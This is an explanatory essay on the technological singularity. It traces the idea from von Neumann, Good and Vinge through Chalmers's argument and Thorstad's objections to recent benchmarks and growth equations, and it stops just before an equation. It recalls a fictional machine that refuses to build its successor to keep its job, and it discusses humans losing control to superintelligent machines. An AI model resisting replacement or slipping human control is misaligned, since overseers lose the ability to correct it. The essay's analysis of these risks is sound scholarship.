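# The technological singularity: the intelligence explosion, loss of human control, and the claim that history would end

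## What "the singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a proposed turning point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that earlier ways of understanding it fail. In the best-known version, the new intelligence is artificial. People build an AI system that is better than they are at building AI systems, that system builds a better one, and before long this process produces a superintelligence, an intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. People disagree about whether this will happen and what would happen to humans afterwards. Writers also use the word for several conflicting ideas, and much of the confusion about the singularity comes from treating them as one.

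The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops being well behaved. For example, 1/x has a singularity at x = 0. As x shrinks towards zero from the positive side, 1/x grows past every finite number, and at zero it has no value. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density and so no longer describe what happens. People who talk about a singularity in history borrow the idea of a quantity that grows without limit, the idea of a point where theory stops working, or both. Few of the writers who made the idea famous meant the unlimited growth literally.

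### Von Neumann's remark

The first recorded use of "singularity" for human affairs is second-hand. After John von Neumann, a mathematician whose work included the theory of computing machines, died in February 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote an account of his life for the American Mathematical Society. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) mentions a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

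Ulam recorded the idea only in that single sentence, without making clear which of the two men put it forward or giving a mechanism or a date. In the sentence before it, von Neumann worries that people may one day stop valuing abstract science, because humanity's interests can change. This suggests that the subject was how far human life might drift from its present form. The passage does not mention thinking machines, which is a little surprising given that von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata.

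On the following page Ulam added that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his views of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first known, and it cannot pass through a singularity. Von Neumann may therefore have meant a point at which the past stops being a guide. This is a guess, though a natural one because both men were mathematicians. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, but nothing in Ulam's sentence shows that von Neumann meant it so precisely.

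Thirty-five years later, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge looked back for precursors in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have "normal progress" in mind, not the creation of minds superior to ours. On that reading, humans still do all the inventing, and the trouble is that inventions arrive faster than a way of life can adjust to them.

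### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of a thinking machine that designs a better one came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In an IBM research report called *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined such a machine, costing perhaps $100 million. He wrote that there would then be an "explosion", in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer need to work. Another reason he expected a sudden change was that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared some critical size, so only a short time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many superb ones. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

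Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched how such a machine might come about. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but from there a small percentage increase in cost would produce a baby Newton. Its builders could then educate the machine, teach it how it was put together and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In a note, Good defined an "explosive" development as one far faster than any before it in science. Because this compares it only with past developments, an explosive development could still level off.

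The most quoted version of the idea comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself intellectual work, such a machine would be better at it than its human makers and could produce something better than itself. The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that human intelligence could not keep up with. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

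Good used "ultraintelligent" for what later writers call superintelligent. By his definition, an ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, including machine design. The definition does not guarantee that each generation of machines will improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough, to keep the process going. Good assumed that it would when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

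B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied in the paper that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, and that Bowden had overlooked what would follow. Good also recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think this a serious obstacle to the loop, because the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment until it became unrecognizable.

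Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to improve AI systems, whether or not the gains accelerate. It includes both a system building its successor and a system rebuilding itself. In an intelligence explosion, the gains do accelerate, as AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones. The distinction matters because people have already built systems that improve themselves in some respect. In *Will AI kill us all*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) gives three examples. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, inside a learning framework that its human designers had fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly modifies its own coding software and tests the results, and some of the modifications make it better at making further ones. AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including algorithms that help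 train the language model it runs on. Klainerman denies that any of these comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence, but all three are self-improvement whether or not he is right.

### Vinge and the end of the human era

Good suspected that what followed the intelligence explosion would be hard to predict. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, made this passing remark his main point.

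Vernor Vinge told the magazine *Locus* that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* reproduces part of the interview under *Singularity*. In January 1983 he published a piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then have reached "a kind of singularity". He compared the change to the "knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole, because nobody on this side of it could see through. His evidence came from science fiction, which he also wrote. He believed the prospect already haunted the genre's writers because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. In his view, anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress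 enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Stewart Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, explained the comparison with a black hole for lay readers. A black hole is surrounded by an event horizon, a boundary from inside which not even light escapes, so an outside observer learns nothing of what happens there. The singularity proper is at the centre, where, in a line Brand took from Stephen Hawking, the laws of science and the ability to predict would both break down. Vinge's sentence in *Omni* mixes the two, because he refers to the centre but needs the horizon for his comparison. Brand also described the stories in which Vinge used the idea, which date from 1984 to 1986 and later appeared together as *Across Realtime*. Their characters come back from a spell outside time, in devices called "bobbles", to find an Earth without people. They work out that inventions which used to take years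 had been coming in months and then in days before the record stopped.

The standard statement of the idea is the paper Vinge wrote for a March 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He opened by forecasting that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and continued: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

He saw four ways of getting there:

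- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these routes produces an intelligence that is purely a machine. Retellings tend to omit this. Klainerman, for example, describes the greater intelligences in the *Omni* piece as superintelligent AI. Vinge called the network and interface routes "Intelligence Amplification" and thought they were very likely easier than pure AI, because humans already embody solutions to the hardest problems of development. He had hoped they would also be safer, but by the end of the paper he was no longer sure.

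Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would come after the singularity, and thought the best was the rise of humankind. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, in which every trial happens in the real world. Humans can ask "what if" and run the trial in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that if people now build something that runs such simulations much faster still, the result will differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals.

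Taken literally, this argument is about speed, which Vinge considered less important than the kind of mind. He called a mind equivalent to a human one but much faster "weak superhumanity", and a better kind of mind "strong superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for what felt to the dog like a thousand years, would produce any human insight. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. But the comparison between thinking and natural selection indicates only how much faster than ours a mind could be, not how much better.

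The human era could end without humans dying, though Vinge listed physical extinction as one possibility. He also imagined a hopeful outcome in which humans became their own successors and could achieve immortality, with kind treatment for those who chose to stay as they were. Even this made him uneasy, because a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could eventually have with the person it used to be. In both the good and bad outcomes, unaltered humans are no longer the most capable minds on Earth, and progress no longer depends on them. Vinge also held that if the singularity can happen, it will, whatever governments decide.

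He was less consistent about what makes an event a singularity. In one passage he wrote that superhumanity is "the essence of the Singularity", and in another he said the same of the "intellectual runaway". A superhuman mind that never managed to build a better one would fit the first description but not the second.

### Three schools

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, popularized the idea in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argues that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially or faster because each technology helps to build the next, a pattern he calls accelerating returns. By extending this trend, he predicts human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045, with human and machine intelligence merging. His tone is very different from Vinge's. He sees the singularity as a continuation of progress already under way, and he readily describes what he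 expects it to look like.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with smarter-than-human AI, was irritated by the resulting confusion. To clear it up, he divided discussion of the singularity into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim in a post on the institute's blog (Yudkowsky, 2007).

He put Kurzweil in the school of *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so people are wrong to expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that this change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

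Vinge represents the *event horizon* view of the singularity. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it and be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all. The argument is that you would have to play chess at the level of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, to know where it would move, and you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

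The third school, the *intelligence explosion*, is that of Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, one improvement would lead to about ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) before the process died out. Above 1, the expected total is unbounded, and growth continues until something outside the loop, such as a physical limit, stops it.

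The core claims are compatible, but Yudkowsky complained that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. An adherent of the event horizon will object that the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. An adherent of the intelligence explosion will object that the old curve no longer applies, because it reflects how fast human engineers improved chips, and AI would now be designing them.

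Kurzweil's dates illustrate the conflict. He and Vinge both used the trend in computer hardware to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, but they differ on what happens after machines reach human level. Vinge expected minds greater than ours to follow shortly afterward, and he expected the old models to fail at that point. Kurzweil puts human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, extends his curve through the sixteen years between them, and describes how people will live at the end. If Vinge is right, nobody is in a position to write that description, whereas Kurzweil's view implies that much of life after the singularity can be predicted.

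It is unclear how firmly Vinge held the strong claim. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, he called the future beyond the singularity "completely unknowable". In *Locus* in 2001, he called it "in some sense unknowable". His 1993 paper also contains several paragraphs of guesses about that future, including that minds will exchange thoughts at very high bandwidth and will copy and merge parts of themselves.

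Yudkowsky considered Vinge's thesis the original meaning of "singularity", which is fair if we leave out von Neumann's earlier use of the word. He was more critical of a definition from the Extropians, an early group of technological optimists. They had used the word for the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow, and he objected that nothing seems to follow from this definition.

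People still use the term loosely. In February 2025 Elon Musk placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity", and that June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said humanity had already passed it. Klainerman reads "event horizon" as now meaning a point of no return, whereas Vinge used the black hole to describe a limit on what anyone can see. In July 2026 Altman said that the singularity had arrived, but he described it as part of one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. That describes accelerating change, a rival to the idea Vinge named the singularity.

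### Four claims under one name

Yudkowsky's schools sort people. The claims themselves divide a little differently, into four, and someone can accept any one of them without the rest.

Runaway growth is Good's claim that once AI systems can design better AI systems, capability rises ever faster, at least for a time. Because the claim is about a rate, evidence on how the pace of research changes when researchers improve is directly relevant.

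Vinge's unpredictability claim is that people before the singularity cannot foresee what comes after it. The claim does not depend on runaway growth, because the chess argument, if it works at all, applies even to a single superhuman mind that never improves. Fast growth does not establish the claim either, since an astronomer can predict a very rapid process when the laws are known.

Loss of control, or disempowerment, means that humans lose the ability to steer their societies, either suddenly or gradually. Vinge thought Good had passed over this, and wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees. But people might also lose control to ordinary machines, without an intelligence explosion, by handing over one decision after another. And if a superintelligence reliably did as people asked, they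 would keep control, but in a world they could not have predicted.

The last of the four, the end of history, is the oldest and the vaguest. Von Neumann and Ulam spoke of human affairs that could not continue as we know them, and Vinge of a human era that would be over. Either phrase could mean that humans die out, or that they live on but no longer make the decisions that matter. Vinge is unlikely to have meant that change would stop, since he described that as the outcome if the singularity never arrived. In that case, computer hardware would level off, nothing would ever wake up, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also "an end of progress".

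## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the case against it

Good gave only a brief argument for his claim that an intelligence explosion would follow the first ultraintelligent machine. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, filled in the missing steps. He set the argument out as numbered premises so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. In simplified wording, it runs:

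1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, superintelligence will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers defines "human-level" as at least as intelligent as an average person, and superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a human-level machine whose descendants took forty years to become superintelligent would still fit his definition.

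A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war could be one, and so could a ban on the research. The machines might also see no advantage in building their own replacements. Chalmers defined the term narrowly because, if it covered everything that could prevent a singularity, his conclusion would amount to little more than that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. If nothing can be much more intelligent than a human, for example, then one of his premises is false, and that doesn't count as a defeater. He admitted that the line is blurry for shortages of energy or money.

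Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, with people or machines deciding not to continue building more intelligent systems. His conclusion is therefore weaker than Vinge's, which did not allow for such a choice.

### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers reply that a computer could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

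Whether human-level AI leads to something better depends on how people built it. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Similarly, past a certain point, a more faithful emulation of a brain is no more intelligent. With machine learning, by contrast, engineers can usually improve the algorithm or train it for longer. If the first human-level AI came from a method that was not extendible, premise 2 would hold only if that AI helped people find an extendible one.

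Premise 3 is stronger because it requires each new system to have a way of building a better one, and the improvements to add up to superintelligence. Without such a method, even a highly intelligent machine could not continue the series.

Recent mathematics is a good example of an extendible method. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, recalls that the headline news in mid-2025 was AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put it level with the world's best high-school students. About sixteen months later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. This progress strongly supports premise 2 for one kind of ability. It supports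 premise 3 much less, because proving theorems is not the same as building a better AI.

For premise 3, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never reaches 22%.

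Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he suspected that returns would, if anything, increase. As evidence, he argued that a relatively small advantage in design ability over the average human allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while the average human designs nothing of importance.

This is weak evidence. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the example is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to do what he did.

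Chalmers has a better version of the argument, which does not mention intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying capacity, meaning one where systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more still. Programming ability might be one. Other capacities that people care about, such as the ability to do science, must also rise with it. This version is easier to test. Measuring how well AI systems do AI research provides evidence about the self-amplifying capacity, and measuring how well they prove theorems provides evidence about a capacity that might rise with it.

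### What Thorstad rejects

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He rejects the hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving machines will then grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim starts out implausible and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Fast growth today would not be enough, because many things grow quickly for a while and then level off, as world population is expected to.

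This is a more dramatic hypothesis than the one Chalmers defends. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he treats such steady growth as often too slow for an explosion. But twenty years easily fits Chalmers's timetable of "within decades", so someone could agree with Thorstad that there will be no runaway growth and still expect superintelligence on that timetable. To refute Chalmers, the objections have to show that growth would nearly stop before reaching superintelligence, which is harder than showing that it would not accelerate.

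### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but later ones are warier and live deeper, so each takes longer. His examples include drug research, where a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. In agriculture, rich countries raised research spending by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

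The example closest to AI is semiconductor research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, as Thorstad reports. Keeping up Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

Moore's law nevertheless held for all those years because the industry kept adding researchers and money. Thorstad says this cannot go on, and with human researchers he is probably right. But in an intelligence explosion, AI is supposed to supply the extra researchers. If each generation of AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder, progress speeds up even though productivity per researcher is falling. If it adds effort more slowly, progress slows down. The eighteenfold fall measures how quickly one field got harder,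 but not how quickly AI would add research effort.

Thorstad anticipates part of this reply. He says fishing-out is a feature of problems, not of the agents who work on them, so using artificial researchers cannot eliminate it.

Mathematics is a reasonable place to check. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. The total was 32, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The count therefore does not support the idea that AI is only good at finding counterexamples, which might come down to patient searching.

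These problems were hard for people, but many turned out to be much easier for machines. Thorstad is right that researchers solve the easiest problems first, but how easy a problem is depends partly on who is trying to solve it. Machines may therefore still make plenty of progress in a field that seems to have few easy problems left for humans.

The supply may still be limited. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and on October 6, 2026 it published results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Their own very rough estimate is that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. At that price it makes sense to try every problem, but the model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten.

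The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in September that people are now mining good open problems like a non-renewable resource, and that such problems could become scarce. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as computing a very distant digit of pi, but very few problems teach anybody anything. Tao compares the situation to running short of drinking water in the middle of an ocean. The depletion he describes resembles that of Thorstad's pond, but is much faster. A burst of discoveries followed by a slowdown would fit both the 2026 results and the general pattern of falling research productivity.

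These theorems have so far had little effect on AI itself. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) said he knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in computing, but the improvement is so small that he does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. He does expect practical uses once people understand the new ideas. In terms of Chalmers's better argument, AI's mathematical ability has risen sharply, but nobody has yet shown that this helps make better AI.

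### Physical limits, and how to measure intelligence

Thorstad also points to physical limits. Packing more transistors onto a chip takes more energy and risks overheating it, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He expects any route to better AI to run into similar obstacles eventually.

Chalmers had already accepted that there are limits to intelligence, but he argued that humans are unlikely to be anywhere near them, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached them. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is impossible. It does not show how quickly anyone could build a superintelligence, since a chip factory takes time to build however intelligent its designer is.

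But the explosion might not need new factories. Some researchers now study a "software-only" version, in which AI systems improve AI software fast enough to keep the process going on a fixed stock of chips. The size of an atom doesn't directly limit this version. Thorstad suggests that software may also be close to its best achievable performance, since people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, but he doesn't give evidence that it is.

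Another objection is that better hardware increases intelligence less than people assume. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad rightly thinks few people would accept. He also cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly in each of five fields: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

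Whether an improvement counts as linear depends on the scale, though. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, where every 400-point advantage multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in Elo points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither Elo points nor odds are obviously the correct measure of how good a program is at chess.

The same problem affects Chalmers's argument. He admitted that if it works for one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure for which it fails. Thorstad reasonably asks proponents for a measure that has grown exponentially and that also explains why more of it makes a system better at designing AI. The most direct way to meet this request is to measure how much faster a better researcher gets AI research done, instead of measuring intelligence.

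### Computing power as a bottleneck

The slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if you can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm as much as you like but cannot speed up the rest, the whole algorithm gets at most ten times faster. In AI research, the bottleneck may well be experiments. Thousands of AI systems doing research would still have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

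How much limited computing power would slow an intelligence explosion depends on how easily research labour can substitute for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. More labour can keep making up for a fixed supply of chips if the elasticity is above one, but the chips eventually limit progress if it is below one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024.

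Their two models gave opposite answers. In the baseline model, labour substitutes for computing power very well, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. In the other, which accounts for frontier experiments using more computing power as the leading AI models grow, the two are complements and more labour soon stops helping. Which estimate to believe depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Almost all the labour in the data was human, so applying either estimate to vast quantities of AI labour is a large extrapolation.

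A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) aims to measure this skill in AI models as part of "research taste", the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark gives the model a problem and tests the other two abilities.

The model being tested acts as the Researcher, describing experiments but never writing the code for them. A separate Coder, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, runs each experiment and reports back, so that a model can't score well just by being a good programmer. The eight tasks are unpublished AI research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, and each attempt gets up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

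Twenty-four human experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind also attempted the tasks, at least two per task, with the same Coder and the same budgets. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The human baseline for each task is the best attempt by any expert.

The main result is a "compute multiplier". If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then.

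These numbers appear to support an intelligence explosion, but the same experiment gives weaker support when final scores are compared without regard to how long each run took. On this measure, the models' performance has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no statistically significant break.

Both trends can hold at once. Late in a run, extra computing usually brings only a small improvement, so a slightly better model can reach the expert's score much sooner. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds one point. A model that would be one point ahead with equal computing time needs half the expert's time to match the expert's score, and a model two points ahead needs a quarter. The compute multiplier is still the right measure for the bottleneck question, which concerns how many chip-hours good judgment saves, but a rising multiplier doesn't mean that results are improving at the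 same pace.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models can save computing by reasoning more. Having Claude Opus 5.0 reason at much greater length between experiments made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient for 53% more money. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. In another test, models predicted the results of 1,173 experiments. The best have closed about half the gap between the error from guessing the previous score and the lowest error that random noise allows. A model that closed the rest could skip many of its experiments.

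The biggest weakness of TasteVal is that its tasks are small and tidy. Each fits on a single chip, and the model quickly gets a reliable score for each attempt. When the scoring method was withheld on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models tested fell by half or more, though with so few tasks neither fall was statistically significant. Work at a leading lab is messier and involves much larger training runs. If Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate is right, those runs would be the bottleneck, and TasteVal does not measure how much good taste would save there.

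The models also didn't come up with anything very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model classify 540 of the solutions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most either tuned an existing recipe or combined published ones. The experts' solutions contained nothing new either, which suggests that working for 40 hours on one chip doesn't reward invention. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI can optimize but not invent. In mathematics, AI has already produced new ideas. Aaronson cites Dana Moshkovitz, who worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. She said that OpenAI's proof of it contains a completely new construction.

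TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problems to work on, and AI seems worse at that. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning et al., 2026) gave six language models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, this test would give a low score to a brilliant idea that no human had. Researchers at Anthropic instead asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human expert.

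TasteVal is more relevant to Chalmers's argument than theorem proving is, because designing AI experiments is part of designing AI. It shows that a machine can now beat good human researchers at that part, at least on small problems. Premise 3 also requires a system with better taste to build a successor with better taste still. TasteVal did not test this, because it only compared models that AI companies had already built. Putting its three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model raised the estimated probability of an explosion driven by research taste alone from 51% to 88%. TasteVal calls this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as it does on the eight tasks tested.

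### Whether anyone has seen an explosion

On November 30, 2025, shortly before the TasteVal trend changed, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no intelligence explosion had occurred in the sixty years since Good's paper. El Louadi's main points were that no AI system had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement, that human researchers had made every major architectural breakthrough from 2023 to 2025, that progress had followed smooth curves with no sign of a sudden acceleration, and that progress was getting more expensive, whereas an intelligence explosion should make it cheaper.

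El Louadi's point about smooth curves has held up least well. TasteVal places the break in its trend at December 11, 2025, eleven days after the date on his paper. His own evidence was also weaker than it looks, because he calculated the line on his graph rather than plotting measured results. He combined the growth in computing power with a known scaling law, a formula for how a model's errors shrink as computing power grows. That formula is smooth, so the line was almost bound to be smooth too. Still, final scores on TasteVal show no break, so he could fairly say that the acceleration is in efficiency and not in what the models achieve.

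His figures on cost are hard to interpret. He reports that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6. Scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks, whatever is happening to research productivity. Rising spending doesn't rule out a feedback loop either, because companies may spend more when each dollar achieves more.

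El Louadi's point about human inventors has held up better. The TasteVal solutions support it, and the mathematical results only show that AI can be inventive in a different field. Jaffe and Sherburn mention reports that AI agents are automating a large amount of research inside the leading labs, but that work could be coding and tuning to carry out human ideas.

El Louadi is also still right that nobody has shown an AI system improving itself in a sustained and open-ended way. In TasteVal, people wrote the tasks and decided what counted as success, and OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems for its model. But El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an explosion should make us more sceptical that one is coming. Most of those years provide very little evidence, because Good's loop only starts once machines are better than people at designing machines. Until recently they were much worse, so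 there would have been no explosion whether or not Good was right. The lack of an explosion would be much stronger evidence if AI systems took over most AI research and progress still failed to speed up.

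## How fast self-improvement could grow: the mathematics

Whether research speeds up once AI is doing it depends on how much each gain in capability helps to produce the next. Most mathematical models put this into one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of capability, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r sets the strength of the feedback. If r is negative, progress slows as A rises. If r is 0, capability has no effect on the speed of progress, and A rises in a straight line. If r is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. For example, when r = ½, A grows roughly as the square of time. If r is 1, the speed of progress is proportional to capability, so A grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time.

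Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Take r = 2 and k = 1, with A starting at 1. Rearranging the equation gives dA/A² = dt, and integrating both sides gives 1 − 1/A = t, so

A = 1/(1 − t)

A reaches 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999. At t = 1 it has no finite value. This is called singular growth because A passes every finite level before some finite date, and its graph has a vertical asymptote at that date.

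In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) got the same curve from a model in which each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If humans add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, then speed follows the r = 2 equation and becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought his assumption about knowledge was "surely too optimistic", but the model still produced a singularity when he weakened it considerably.

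Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) tried exponents closer to 1. He found that with k = 1 and A starting at 1, an exponent r of 1.1 puts the asymptote at t = 10, and 1.01 puts it at t = 100. The asymptote moves further away as r approaches 1, but disappears only when r reaches 1.

### Where r comes from

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models derive r from the economics of research. They start with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

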